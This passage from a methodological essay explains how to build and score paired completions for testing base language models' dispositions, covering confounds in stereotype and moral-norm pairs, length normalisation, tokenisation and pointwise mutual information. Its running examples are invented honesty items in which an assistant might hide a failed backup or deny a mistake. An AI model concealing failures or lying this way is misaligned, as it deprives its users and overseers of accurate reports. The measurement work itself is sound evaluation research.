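where L is the percentage of comparisons in which the model prefers a meaningful completion to the meaningless one, and S is the percentage in which it prefers the stereotype to the anti-stereotype. A random model gets 50 × 50 / 50 = 50 out of 100, and one with L = 90 and S = 60 gets 72. For honesty pairs the danger is smaller, since the ideal preference rate is 100% and a hopeless model lands at 50%, but a meaningless option would still distinguish a model with no preference from one that hasn't followed the context.

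They also tried a neutral option, neither stereotype nor anti-stereotype, but dropped it because workers had trouble staying neutral and reviewers often classified the "neutral" sentences as one or the other. Anyone planning a neutral control for a moral test should expect the same difficulty.

The stereotypes and anti-stereotypes also differ in tone. A sentiment classifier rated 41% of the stereotypes negative, compared with 33% of the anti-stereotypes. A model that gives positive text higher likelihood would therefore look slightly less biased than it is.

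In *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, Blodgett and colleagues (2021) audited four sets of contrasting sentences, including *CrowS-Pairs* and *StereoSet*, and found that it was often unclear what they measured. Some sentences expressed no real stereotype, some pairs changed several things at once, and some contrasted groups that are not comparable. On the *CrowS-Pairs* code page, its developers now warn users that the problems are significant enough that the data may not be a good indicator of social bias in language models.

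Some of these faults appear in the examples that Nangia and colleagues chose for their own paper. One pair sets "People from the Middle East smell strongly of perfumes" against "People from the Canada smell strongly of perfume". Besides naming a different group, the second sentence drops the "s" from "perfumes" and has an ungrammatical "the", which alone could lower its score. Another pair contrasts "mentally ill people" with "white people", although the two groups are not counterparts. In a third, Danny has to force his partner, James in one sentence and Judy in the other, to watch football. The paper counts this pair as violating a stereotype about gay men, but a reader could as easily see the stereotype that gay men dislike football, and the version with Judy fits an old stereotype about women. The *StereoSet* pair quoted earlier compares a seven-word completion with a four-word one, and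 "pacifist" is an odd opposite for "terrorist", since most people are neither.

These pairs all passed a majority check or something close to it. The checkers judged whether a stereotype was present, so their agreement is weak evidence that a pair was free of other problems.

### What controls for other norms add

Liga and colleagues, unusually, report what went wrong with their first set of pairs and then build a second. They wanted to know which internal parts of a model produce its moral verdicts, and examined seven open-weight base models and the instruction-tuned version of each.

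The first set has 73 moral pairs, such as "Lying to save innocent lives is morally" and "Lying to save your public face is morally". The contexts in a pair differ, but the completions are the same. A program adds up the probabilities of approving next words such as "justified" and subtracts those of disapproving ones such as "wrong". The controls are 32 descriptive pairs that don't concern anyone's conduct, such as the weather in Paris in summer and in winter. A later expansion added 189 pairs about non-moral norms to an original 32, and 73 more descriptive pairs.

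The two versions had the same number of tokens in only 64% of the moral pairs, 15% of the 221 non-moral norm pairs, and 38% of the 105 descriptive pairs. The non-moral norm pairs also tended to contrast whole sentences, and 81% of the added ones shared no opening words.

Unequal lengths caused errors in their experiments. To find which components matter, they copied each one's output, position by position, from the run on the better version into the run on the worse one and checked whether the verdict changed. When the lengths differed, every position after the edit lined up with the wrong word. One result, an apparent division of the components' behaviour into two types, was entirely a by-product of this misalignment. In all 665 combinations of model and pair, the type depended on whether the worse version had more tokens.

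The descriptive controls also misled Liga and colleagues, because these pairs differed from the moral ones in subject, answer words and ending ("is typically" instead of "is morally"). In Llama-3.2-1B, attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, had on average 2.25 times as much effect on the moral pairs as on the descriptive ones. This could suggest that the model treats morality specially, but the ratio fell to 1.03 when the moral pairs were compared with 81 pairs about other norms that had the same ending and answer words.

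A similar test showed that 91 internal features of the same model mostly detected the word "morally". The features were active on moral prompts and almost inactive on neutral ones, with average activations of 0.150 and 0.001. Changing the last word of the neutral prompts to "morally" raised their average activation to 0.096, and ending the moral prompts in "typically" lowered theirs to 0.007.

For the second set they wrote 282 pairs and fixed the form in advance. The two versions of each pair differ in one to three tokens and have equal token counts for all 14 models. Moral pairs and pairs about other norms use the same four sentence templates in similar proportions, and no phrase contains a word that the program counts as an answer. They also showed every pair both with and without "morally" at the end. The non-moral norms are prudence, etiquette, taste and the quality of evidence, as in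 these examples:

| Standard | Better version starts | Worse version starts | Both continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral | Comforting | Mocking | a crying child at the playground |
| Prudence | Inspecting | Forgetting | the tent before the first camping trip |
| Etiquette | Greeting | Avoiding | the host when you arrive at a party |
| Evidence | Verifying | Trusting | a surprising statistic before citing it |

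Five annotators rated 242 of the pairs without knowing the intended labels or the expected results. A pair stayed if at least four of them chose the intended better version and at least four saw the intended kind of standard in it, and 227 pairs passed. If people guessed between two versions, four or more would agree with the author about 19% of the time, so the second requirement makes the filter much stricter. All 15 rejected pairs failed on the kind of standard. For example, annotators might see a pair that the author meant to be about evidence as equally about morals. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the annotators reached 0.977 on which version was better and only 0.335 on how much worse the other one was. Matching pairs for severity, so that a lie is as bad as a theft, therefore looks much harder than labelling them.

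With these pairs, the ten heads in each model that had seemed most specific to morality accounted for about the same share of the total effect for moral pairs as for the other norms. The ratio of the two shares was 1.00 with the word "morally" and 0.90 without it. The models appear to use the same mechanisms to judge cruelty, rudeness and careless camping.

These results concern components inside the model, but the same reasoning applies to preference rates. Suppose a base model prefers the honest completion by an average of 1.5 nats. If it also prefers greeting the host and inspecting the tent by 1.5 nats, the result on the honesty pairs probably reflects a general lean towards well-regarded conduct rather than honesty in particular. That may not matter to a researcher who only wants to know whether the model leans towards good conduct, but a researcher who wants to claim that a change in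 training data made the model more honest needs the preference for honesty to change while the preferences for other norms stay the same.

Even this control has limits. Liga and colleagues added 58 pairs in which something good or bad happens to a person but nobody's conduct is judged. Without the word "morally", the heads carried the same share on these pairs as on the pairs about norms. The heads therefore respond to more than norms.

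They dropped a pair from a model's analysis unless the model scored the better version at least 0.02 higher than the worse one. That makes sense for finding what produces a preference, but it would ruin a test of how often the model has the preference, because the model would prefer the better version in 100% of the remaining pairs. A test of dispositions has to select its pairs before anyone sees the tested model's scores.

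### Pairs written by language models

Writing hundreds of matched pairs by hand is slow. A language model can produce them in minutes, but its text repeats certain phrases, a standard sentence structure and a recognisable tone. If these patterns appear equally in both completions, they mostly cancel in the margin, and the main loss is variety, because 500 pairs may amount to a few dozen ideas with the names changed. If they appear unequally, they can bias the margin. For example, an instruction-tuned model may write the acceptable completion in its own helpful voice and the unacceptable one in an imitation of a different voice. A base model whose pretraining data contains a lot of assistant-written text will tend to score the helpful voice higher, whatever the completion proposes to do.

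A related fault is an unacceptable completion that is exaggerated. A model asked for a deceptive reply may write "I will hide the failure, because deceiving you serves my secret plan." Hardly anyone writes like that, so nearly every base model will assign the honest reply a much higher likelihood, and the comparison won't show which models are inclined to lie. The unacceptable completion should be something a person in that position might really say. The people who check the labels can also rate how believable each completion is.

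A language model that checks pairs written by a similar model is likely to miss the same errors, so replacing human checkers with a model needs some thought. Liga and colleagues had three language models check the labels of the 262 pairs they added to their first set, and an author reviewed the flagged items and a sample of 30. For their second set they used human annotators instead and asked them not to use AI assistants, though they don't report that the models had labelled badly.

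A mechanical check is to train a classifier on the completions without their contexts, then test whether it picks the acceptable one in pairs it has not seen. On 100 such pairs, guessing would usually give between 40 and 60 right answers, so a score of 85 means that the completions alone predict the label. A high score can be legitimate, because in a pair like "admitted the failure" and "hid the failure" the label is in the words, and a good classifier should find it. A more informative version gives the classifier only features that should not matter, such as length, punctuation and common function words. If it still scores 85, the acceptable and unacceptable completions differ in style. Pairs built from the same template have to stay on the same side of the split between training and test data, or the classifier may succeed by recognising the template.

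Crossed pairs pass the check automatically. If "failed" is the honest word in one context and the false word in its twin, any classifier that can't see the context gets exactly one of the two right. For the same reason, the tested model's general preference for either word can't raise its average margin. The check does not detect twin contexts that differ in more than the facts. For instance, the language model that wrote them may have made the story of the failed backup longer and more dramatic than the story of the successful one, so somebody still has to read the pairs.

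## How should continuations of different lengths be compared?

Writers can avoid the length problem by making the two completions the same length, but this isn't always possible. Admitting a mistake usually takes more words than denying it, and two replies with the same number of words can still have different numbers of tokens. The evaluator then has to choose how to adjust the scores for length, and that choice can change which completion scores higher.

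### The sum, the mean and the length in bytes

Summing log-probabilities favours short completions, because adding words can never raise the total. "The backup failed" scores at least as high as "The backup failed because I forgot to check the disk", since every sample that opens with the second also opens with the first. Part of this advantage arises because the short completion's score also counts replies that continue past it. Scoring a full stop or an end-of-text marker as well removes that part.

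The per-token mean divides the summed log-probability by the number of tokens. Suppose one completion has ten tokens with probability 0.5 each, and another has four tokens with probability 0.3 each. The sums are −6.93 and −4.82, so the model is about eight times as likely to write the short one. The means are −0.69 and −1.20, so the mean ranks the long one higher. The mean measures how predictable the tokens are on average, and a text can have a high mean even if the model almost never writes it.

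Padding can also raise the mean. If we add six tokens of stock phrasing, each with probability 0.9, to the four-token completion, its sum falls to −5.45, but its mean rises from −1.20 to −0.54 and exceeds that of the other completion. Any added token raises the mean if it is more predictable than the average so far. In an honesty test, a reply full of office boilerplate would therefore have a high mean whether or not it was truthful.

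If the shorter text has the higher mean log-probability, it also has the higher summed log-probability. So whenever the two rules disagree, the shorter text has the higher sum and the longer one has the higher mean.

Token counts depend on the tokeniser, so some evaluators divide by the number of characters or bytes instead. EleutherAI's Language Model Evaluation Harness, maintained by Biderman and colleagues, reports accuracy on many multiple-choice tasks using both the summed log-probability and that sum divided by length in bytes. A completion's byte length is the same for every model, which helps when comparing models with different tokenisers. Dividing by length in characters or bytes also favours long words, because a ten-letter word gets a better score than an equally probable three-letter one. Per-byte scores aren't comparable across languages, since an unaccented English letter takes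 one byte and most Chinese characters take three.

### Correcting for rare words

Rare words lower a score just as extra length does. The syntactic log-odds ratio, or SLOR, corrects for both:

SLOR = (p − u) / ℓ

Here p is the log-probability of the text under the model, ℓ is its number of tokens, and u is its unigram log-probability, which is the log-probability it would have if each token were drawn at random according to its frequency in the training data. Lau, Clark and Lappin (2017) compared several scores with people's ratings of sentences, and SLOR predicted the ratings best. Tjuatja, Neubig and colleagues (2024) explain in *What Goes Into a LM Acceptability Judgment?* that SLOR adjusts for length and word frequency because length and rare words lower a model's probability for a sentence but hardly affect how acceptable people find it.

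Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, apply SLOR to part of a sentence. They divide the probability of that part given the words before it by its unigram probability, then average the log over its tokens. They were comparing models trained on altered versions of a corpus, and the alterations also changed word frequencies. Safety researchers face the same problem when they compare pretraining mixtures. For example, adding a thousand documents about deceptive assistants makes the word "deceived" more common, which could raise the score of every completion that contains it.

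To compare the rules, suppose the ten-token completion above uses short, common words and has 40 characters and a unigram log-probability of −55. The four-token completion uses longer, rarer words and has 30 characters and a unigram log-probability of −32.

| Rule | Ten tokens at 0.5 | Four tokens at 0.3 | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | −6.93 | −4.82 | Four tokens |
| Per-token mean | −0.69 | −1.20 | Ten tokens |
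| Per-character mean | −0.173 | −0.161 | Four tokens |
| SLOR | 4.81 | 6.80 | Four tokens |

The SLOR values are positive because the model finds both texts far more probable than their word frequencies alone would suggest.

SLOR assumes that every model needs the same amount of correction. Tjuatja and colleagues test this with a more flexible formula, MORCELA:

MORCELA = (p − βu + γ) / ℓ

Setting β to 1 and γ to 0 gives SLOR. A smaller β removes less of the frequency effect. A positive γ adds a fixed amount before the division, which raises the scores of short texts more than those of long ones. Tjuatja and colleagues estimated β and γ separately for each model by linear regression on people's ratings of 1,450 sentences from a linguistics journal. The models were Pythia and OPT base models with 70 million to 30 billion parameters.

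MORCELA matched the human ratings better than SLOR did for every model. For the two largest Pythia models, it raised the correlation by up to 0.17 over SLOR and 0.33 over the plain sum. The published figures imply correlations of about 0.66 for MORCELA, 0.49 for SLOR and 0.33 for the sum. The ceiling is 0.86, the correlation between two random halves of the human ratings. Most of the gain came from γ, and fitting β alone gave little or no improvement.

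Every fitted γ was positive, so dividing by length overcorrects, and every fitted β was below 1, so SLOR overcorrects for frequency. Better models, mostly the larger ones, needed a smaller β and a larger γ. Tjuatja and colleagues attribute the fall in β to better use of context. For example, the name of a chemical compound is rare in general but common in chemistry articles, so a model that recognises that a text is about chemistry needs little correction for the name's rarity. In the Pythia family, the models whose predictions depended least on a token's overall frequency also tended to have the smallest β.

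MORCELA is hard to use for dispositions because it has to be fitted to human ratings. Fitting it to ratings of good conduct would adjust the score until it agreed with the raters, which defeats the purpose of measuring the model. An evaluator could fit its two parameters on ordinary sentences and reuse them, but they may not carry over. In *A Systematic Assessment of Language Models with Linguistic Minimal Pairs in Chinese*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) tuned MORCELA for three models that had the same size and amount of training text but different tokenisers, and the best values of β were 0.6, 0.7 and 0.1.

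### How much the choice changes results

Liu and colleagues built about 35,000 minimal pairs of Chinese sentences, allowing the two sentences in a pair to differ in length. They split the pairs by which sentence had more tokens. The table shows the percentage of pairs that one of their base models, with 160 million parameters, got right under each rule.

| Rule | Acceptable sentence longer | Same length | Acceptable sentence shorter |
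|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 60.8 | 88.2 | 95.6 |
| Per-token mean | 96.8 | 88.2 | 66.2 |
| Sum divided by the square root of length | 81.6 | 88.2 | 87.6 |
| SLOR | 88.1 | 90.0 | 79.6 |
| MORCELA | 82.3 | 90.1 | 88.5 |

The sum gets 85.9% of all pairs right and the mean 83.7%. The totals are similar, but the table implies that the two rules gave opposite answers on about 13% of all pairs and nearly a third of the pairs with unequal lengths, since they can only disagree in one direction. Their errors roughly cancel here because the set contains both kinds of unequal pair, but they wouldn't cancel in an honesty test where the honest reply is nearly always longer.

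The square-root rule is the α = 1/2 case of a formula proposed by Liu and colleagues, which divides the sum by ℓ^α, with α between 0 and 1. Setting α to 0 gives the plain sum, and setting it to 1 gives the mean. They judge a rule by how close its accuracy on pairs of unequal length comes to its accuracy on pairs of equal length. This assumes that both groups are equally hard, which may not be true, since some grammatical phenomena, such as leaving out a repeated phrase, always change the length and so appear only in the unequal-length group.

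Ueda and colleagues (2024) recommend the stricter remedy of dropping pairs of unequal length. Liu and colleagues object that this restricts what a test can cover. It would remove 42% of the pairs with their main tokeniser and 34% with one that treats each character as a token. The test would then include different pairs for different models, unless the evaluator kept only those of equal length under every tokeniser.

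The best rule also differs between models. *BLiMP-RO* (Popa, Feroiu and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of minimal pairs for Romanian grammar and compares several ways of scoring the same 508 items. A GPT-2 model trained for the paper on 10 million words of video captions got 63.2% right by the sum and 73.4% by the per-token mean. RoGPT2, a Romanian model of similar size with much more training, got 93.9% by the sum and 87.2% by the mean. The gap between the models is therefore 31 points by the sum and 14 by the mean, so an estimate of the effect of training data would depend on the rule.

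Researchers haven't settled on one way to adjust for length. BLiMP-RO uses SLOR for its main results, while CxMP uses the per-token mean. On unpaired sentences, SLOR and the mean did best of the five formulas that Hu and colleagues tried.

### Where the tokeniser puts the boundaries

The same text can correspond to several token sequences. A tokeniser might have a token for "failed" as well as tokens for "fail" and "ed". The probability of the text is the sum of the probabilities of all the sequences that spell it, but evaluators score only the sequence that the tokeniser produces. This usually makes almost no difference, because training text nearly always contains the standard split and the model therefore gives the others very little probability.

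A completion's score can be badly wrong when the boundary between prompt and completion forces an unusual token split. Suppose that after "The backup had" a model gives "failed" a probability of 0.30 and "fail" 0.002, and that it gives "ed" only 0.01 after a separate "fail" token. That last probability is low because "failed" always appeared as one token in training, so a separate "fail" token signals that some other word follows. An evaluator who ends the prompt at "fail" and scores "ed" as the completion gets 0.01. But if no other token begins with "fail", the model's probability that "ed" follows those letters is about 99%. The score is too low by a factor of about a hundred, and no adjustment for length will correct it.

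The same thing can happen less visibly when a program tokenises the prompt and the completion separately and then joins the results, because the tokeniser might have merged characters across the join if it had processed the full string. Comparing the joined tokens with the tokens of the full string shows whether this has happened. Splitting the text between words and starting the completion with the space, as Biderman and colleagues do, usually avoids the problem. Popa and colleagues put a space before every test sentence for the models that read left to right, so that the first word gets the token it would have in the middle of a sentence.

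A model needs an earlier token before it can assign a probability to the first word of a sentence. Popa and colleagues put a beginning-of-text marker before each sentence. Tjuatja and colleagues did the same for the OPT models, but the Pythia models were trained without such a marker, so for Pythia they left the first token out of the sum, the unigram score and the length. If the sentences in a pair started with "Nobody" and "Everybody", this would remove the direct comparison of the two words and keep only their effect on the rest of the sentence. Tests that score a completion after a shared prompt don't have this problem.

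The per-token mean also depends on how the tokeniser splits words. Suppose that two words each have a log-probability of −9, but the tokeniser keeps one whole and splits the other in two. The first piece of the split word might score −8.9 and the second −0.1, since the second is easy to predict from the first. The mean is then −9 for the whole word and −4.5 for the split one. Tokenisers tend to split rare words, so the mean can favour unusual vocabulary simply because it is split into more tokens.

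### Choosing a rule and checking it

The sum of token log-probabilities suits the question of which text the model is more likely to write, provided both completions are finished and of similar length. If one completion needs more words to express its content, the sum still gives the correct log-probability of that wording but understates how often the model expresses the content. The per-token mean is easier to defend for long passages whose lengths differ by accident, since a sum over several hundred tokens may mostly reflect length. Dividing the sum by the number of bytes suits comparisons between models with different tokenisers.

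SLOR makes sense when the completions have to use words of very different frequency, or when the models under comparison were trained on different text. It requires word frequencies, which evaluators often have to approximate. Popa and colleagues used Romanian web pages and Wikipedia for the pretrained models, and Tjuatja and colleagues estimated frequencies for OPT from 100,000 passages generated by the largest OPT model they tested. SLOR can also overcorrect. When a large model already predicts a rare word well from its context, SLOR still raises the score because the word is rare, which favors the completion with the more unusual vocabulary. Mutual-information scoring is an alternative that uses a generic prompt instead of word frequencies.

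No rule is right for every test, so reporting results under several rules helps show whether they are robust. The sum and the mean are the most useful two to start with because they err in opposite directions. If both rank a pair the same way, so does dividing the sum by length^α for any α between 0 (the sum) and 1 (the mean), because the logarithm of the ratio of the two adjusted scores is linear in α. In the example of ten tokens against four, the sum and the mean rank the pair differently, and the ranking changes at an α of about 0.4.

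Suppose a test has 500 honesty pairs and the honest reply is longer in 400 of them. If the preference rate is 45% by the sum and 70% by the mean, the test doesn't establish which replies the model prefers. The evaluator can report the rate separately for pairs in which the honest reply is longer, shorter or equal in length. The sum and the mean always agree on the equal-length pairs, so these are the best guide to the direction of the preference if there are enough of them. If there are too few, the evaluator has to write more of them rather than try another formula.

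## How much of a score reflects wording rather than content?

Even when two completions have the same length, the margin between them still depends on what share of its content's probability each wording gets.

### How wordings compete

Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named the problem in *Surface Form Competition*. One of their examples is a common-sense question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water, with the options "coffee cup", "whirlpool bath", "cup" and "puddle". People pick the whirlpool bath at once. A language model spreads its probability over every possible string, so most of what it gives to the right idea may go to "bathtub", which isn't an option. "Whirlpool bath" is then left with a small share and can lose to "puddle". Similarly, GPT-3 scores "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but scores "U.S. of A." below "Canada".

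*What Makes the Preferred Thinking Direction for LLMs in Multiple-choice Questions?* (2025) gives a simple example. Asked "Who barks?", a hypothetical model assigns a probability of 0.3 to "dog", 0.3 to "puppy" and 0.4 to "cat". The two words for the right animal have a combined probability of 0.6, but if the options are "dog" and "cat", "cat" scores higher.

Competition between wordings distorts scores most when one side of a pair has many more natural wordings than the other. This is a risk in honesty tests because a denial has a few stock forms, such as "everything is fine", while a confession has to describe what went wrong, which people can do in hundreds of ways. Any single confession would then get a small share of the total probability of confessing, and the scores would make the model look more inclined to lie than it is.

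### Dividing by a generic prompt

Holtzman and colleagues' remedy is to ask how much the prompt raises a completion's probability. For a prompt x and a completion y, the pointwise mutual information, or PMI, is

PMI(x, y) = log [P(y | x) / P(y)] = log [P(x | y) / P(x)].

The two forms are equal by Bayes' rule. In the right-hand form, P(x) is the same for every completion, so ranking completions by PMI gives the same order as ranking them by P(x | y), the probability of the prompt given the completion. This ranking always scores the same string, the prompt, so different wordings of a completion don't compete for probability.

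In practice P(y) is hard to estimate. Language models don't learn to produce fragments of documents out of nowhere, and Holtzman and colleagues found that the estimates varied wildly. They replace P(y) with the probability of the completion after a short generic prompt d of the same kind, which gives domain-conditional PMI:

score(y) = log P(y | x) − log P(y | d).

For "The bar closed because", the generic prompt is just "because".

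Suppose the full prompt describes the failed backup and the manager's question, and the generic prompt is "When the manager asked, the assistant". With invented probabilities:

| Completion | After the full prompt | After the generic prompt | Ratio | PMI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "came clean" | 0.02 | 0.01 | 2 | 0.69 |
| "said nothing" | 0.03 | 0.03 | 1 | 0 |

The model gives "said nothing" a higher probability than "came clean", so the ordinary margin is −0.41. "Came clean" has the higher PMI, with a margin of 0.69, because the story of the failed backup doubles the probability of that phrase and leaves the other unchanged. The PMI margin equals the ordinary margin after the full prompt minus the ordinary margin after the generic one: −0.41 − (−1.10) = 0.69.

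To see when this removes the effect of wording, split each completion into its content c and its wording w, as in the formula for disposition pairs:

score(y) = log [P(c | x) / P(c | d)] + log [P(w | c, x) / P(w | c, d)].

The last term is zero if the model divides the content's probability among its wordings in the same proportions after both prompts. The rarity of "U.S. of A." relative to other wordings then cancels. If the full prompt makes a particular style more likely, the proportions change and some of the wording effect stays in the score.

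### How well it worked

Holtzman and colleagues tested eight GPT-2 and GPT-3 models on 16 multiple-choice tests without worked examples in the prompt. Depending on the model, domain-conditional PMI had the best accuracy or tied for it on 62.5% to 86.7% of the tests. These are some of the results for the largest GPT-3 model, in percent correct:

| Test | Summed log-probability | Per-token mean | Domain-conditional PMI |
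|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 |
| COPA (causes and effects) | 85.2 | 82.8 | 89.2 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |
| HellaSwag (story endings) | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |

Many of the wrong endings in HellaSwag are strange in themselves, so they are improbable after any prompt. Dividing an ending's probability by its probability after the generic prompt therefore removes evidence that the ending is wrong. The same would happen with a badly written disposition pair. An exaggerated confession of evil intentions is improbable after any prompt, and PMI would largely remove the effect of the exaggeration on the score.

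To show that competition caused the gains, Holtzman and colleagues reversed COPA. They scored "the bar closed" after each possible cause, such as "it was 3 AM" or "it was crowded", instead of scoring each cause after "The bar closed because", so the scored string was the same for every option. In the original direction, "it was 3 AM" had a log-probability of about −16 and the equally sensible "it was 3:30AM" about −20, so the model gave the first about 55 times the probability of the second. In the reversed version, "the bar closed" had a log-probability of about −12 after either time.

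This example is convincing, but the accuracy figures are less so. All the scoring rules necessarily perform identically on the flipped test, because every option has the same length and the same baseline. Their agreement therefore doesn't support Holtzman and colleagues' view that competition explains the differences between the rules. A better test is whether plain probability improves once the competition is gone. Averaged over the eight models, it got 71.9% right on the original test and 72.7% on the flipped version, while PMI got 74.8% on the original. Removing competition therefore recovered only about a quarter of PMI's gain. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that the flipped sentences are less natural, which may hide some of the effect. PMI may also help for reasons other than competition.

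Later results on base models are mixed. Qian and colleagues compared evaluation set-ups, including PMI. For models with 2 billion parameters, PMI did better in 66% of its comparisons on how clearly scores stood out from chance, but in only 18% on whether scores rose steadily during training. For larger models, the 66% fell to 17%. Dividing by the number of characters was safer at both scales, though only slightly better for the small models.

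### An early use on helpful, honest and harmless replies

Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic soon applied this kind of score to alignment in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). They wrote about 200 comparisons between a better and a worse reply to the same query, with roughly fifty each for helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness and "other". A model got an item right if it scored the better reply higher. They tested base models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters, trained on 400 billion tokens.

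The score was log [P(a | q) / P(a)] for a query q and a reply a. Askell and colleagues chose it over the more usual mean token probability because their replies differed greatly in length. By the chain rule, the score is a sum over the reply's tokens, and each token contributes

log P(token | query, reply so far) − log P(token | reply so far).

A token that is equally predictable with and without the query adds nothing to this score. Stock phrasing, which inflates a per-token mean, therefore barely changes it, and a long reply isn't penalised just for being long.

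Askell and colleagues report that the choice of scoring rule made a significant difference to performance on their comparisons. They also compared the score with the sum and the mean on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed so that larger models would do worse. The trend with model size was similar under all three, but the absolute scores differed greatly. Changing the scoring rule can therefore leave "the larger model prefers true answers more often" true while making "the model prefers true answers 60% of the time" false.

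Askell and colleagues used the comparisons mainly to test a prompt containing fourteen example conversations with a polite and accurate assistant. The prompt raised scores, especially for larger models. Harmlessness scores rose too, although none of the conversations showed the assistant resisting a harmful request. But larger models did somewhat better even without the prompt, and the team did not try to separate good conduct from ability. The models did best on honesty, which the team found ironic, since the same models made things up in conversation. The honesty items mostly test accuracy and expressions of humility, and their fixed labels don't account for what the model knows, which also affects whether a reply is honest.

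They also wrote several paraphrases of many queries but dropped them because the variations rarely confused large models. This suggests that the wording of the queries has little effect on large models. The check did not cover the wording of the replies, which is where surface form competition arises.

### Objections to PMI

PMI measures how much the prompt raises a completion's probability, which can differ sharply from how likely the completion is. In the earlier case, a model puts 0.6 of its probability on owning up to the failed backup and 0.3 on hiding it. Suppose the wording shares are the same after the generic prompt as after the backup story, so that PMI removes them exactly. If the generic prompt gives owning up 0.10 and hiding 0.02, the story multiplies the probability of owning up by 6 and of hiding by 15. PMI is therefore 0.92 nats higher for hiding, although the model is twice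 as likely to write that the assistant owns up. This makes PMI the wrong measure of what the model tends to write, though it may be the right measure of what this particular story brings out.

Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) point out in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* that an answer that fits many questions has a high baseline probability, and so gets an artificially low PMI. In safety tests, that answer is often a refusal. Suppose that after a request to pick a lock, a model gives "I can't help with that" a probability of 0.05, and gives 0.002 to a compliant opening that mentions the lock. After a generic request, the two get 0.01 and 0.00001. The refusal is 25 times as likely as the compliant text after the lock request, but it is only 5 times as likely as it was after the generic request, while the compliant text is 200 times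 as likely. PMI therefore strongly favors compliance, largely because the compliant text repeats the subject of the request.

PMI scoring can also unfairly favor rare wording, because the baseline probability of an unusual phrase is tiny and models are poorly calibrated on very improbable text. If the model's estimate of that baseline is ten times too low, the score rises by 2.3 nats, enough to reverse most close pairs. Wiegreffe and colleagues also note that the ratios are not probabilities, since they can exceed 1 and need not sum to 1. A PMI score therefore doesn't measure how often the model would write something.

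The result also depends on the generic prompt. In the table above, "came clean" won because "When the manager asked, the assistant" gave it a probability of 0.01. A generic prompt that mentions a mistake might give both "came clean" and "said nothing" 0.02. The ratios would then be 1 and 1.5, and "said nothing" would win. Neither prompt is the correct one. According to Wiegreffe and colleagues, OpenAI's researchers found that the method helped GPT-3 on 5 of 17 datasets when they used only "Answer:" or "A:" as the baseline. Holtzman and colleagues got far stronger results with prompts written for each task.

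The baseline's format also matters. *Consistency Without Alignment* (2026), a study of how models choose between listed options, discarded an early neutral prompt because it left out the list. A model's prior over the options exists only when the list is present, and it changes with the number of options. Even after this correction, the study's three scoring rules agreed on the chosen option only 58.0% and 63.4% of the time. Anyone who reports a PMI preference rate should at least repeat the measurement with several generic prompts chosen before seeing the results.

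### When more probability on the listed answers doesn't help

Holtzman and colleagues inferred competition from accuracy. Wiegreffe and colleagues instead put a limit on it directly. They add up the probabilities of the listed answers and call the total the probability mass on answer choices, or PMA. Synonyms of the listed answers can only hold what is left over, so competition is at most 1 − PMA. It cannot have changed the model's choice if

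1 − PMA < P(top answer) − P(runner-up).

If "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, for instance, all other completions share only 0.10. Even if all of that belonged to synonyms of "puddle", their combined probability with "puddle" would be 0.45, still below 0.55.

Written-out completions almost never meet the condition. In the first backup example, "admitted the failure" had a probability of 0.12 and "hid the failure" had 0.03. The remaining 0.85 is far more than the gap of 0.09, so counting other wordings could easily reverse the result. For whole sentences, PMA is close to zero.

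Listing the options in the prompt can raise PMA by showing the model which strings are allowed. Wiegreffe and colleagues tested this on three question-answering tests with six models, three of them base models. With lettered options and one worked example, PMA came close to 100% for every model. On MMLU, listing the options without the question raised average PMA from 0% to 67%, while accuracy stayed near chance. Adding the question raised PMA by only about 3 more points but raised accuracy by about 12.

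Accuracy didn't consistently rise with the probability mass a model put on the listed answers (PMA). For the base models GPT-3 curie and OPT 30B, the rank correlation between PMA and accuracy on MMLU was −0.84, so the prompts with the highest PMA tended to give the worst accuracy. For the instruction-tuned FLAN-T5, the correlation was 1.00. The larger base model, GPT-3 davinci, had moderate correlations whose sign changed from test to test. Scoring by pointwise mutual information (PMI) always improved accuracy when the prompt left out the answer options, but it generally hurt the strongest models, which did best when the prompt included them.

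For base models, they advised leaving the options out and normalising the probabilities. That advice needs some updating because these models date from 2023 or earlier. Mistral-7B, a newer base model, did much better with lettered options in Biderman and colleagues' tests, and Qian and colleagues found that lettered formats become more informative as models grow. In disposition tests too, a prompt can push nearly all of a model's probability onto the two replies under test without making the comparison between them more accurate.

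### Adding up paraphrases

The most direct answer to surface form competition is to score the content itself, by adding the probabilities of all its wordings:

P(content | x) = P(wording 1 | x) + P(wording 2 | x) + …

Adding up the probabilities of every wording of a completion requires the full list of wordings, which, as Wiegreffe and colleagues point out, is rarely available. A researcher can write or generate a sample of paraphrases and add up their probabilities, but the total is only a lower bound, and it may be closer to the true value for one completion than for the other. Six paraphrases of "everything is fine" might cover half of the ways a model would deny the failure, while six confessions might cover a hundredth of the ways it would confess. The comparison would then still be biased by wording, and would understate how likely the model is to confess relative to deny. The paraphrases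 must also not overlap. The probability of "admitted it" already includes the probability of "admitted it and apologised", unless the program also scores the end of the text.

In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) instead score each option by its most probable paraphrase. To test the idea, they trained English and Spanish models from scratch on the same documents, machine-translated for the Spanish models, so that both should have the same knowledge. On ARC Easy, the billion-parameter English model got 71.6% right by summed log-probability and the Spanish one got 66.3%. When they had to write out the answer, they scored 33.1% and 33.2%. PMI narrowed the log-probability gap only from 5.3 points to 4.4 and lowered both models' accuracy by about ten points, in line with Holtzman and colleagues' poor result on the same test.

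Janeiro and colleagues then had Claude Opus 4.6 write up to five alternative wordings for each option. Replacing only the correct answer with its best-scoring paraphrase raised the small models' accuracy on ARC Easy by about 8 points, and replacing only the wrong answers lowered it by about 12. Picking the best of several wordings can never lower an option's score, so the direction of these changes was guaranteed, but their size shows how many answers depend on wording. When every option used its best paraphrase, the gaps between the matched models fell below one point.

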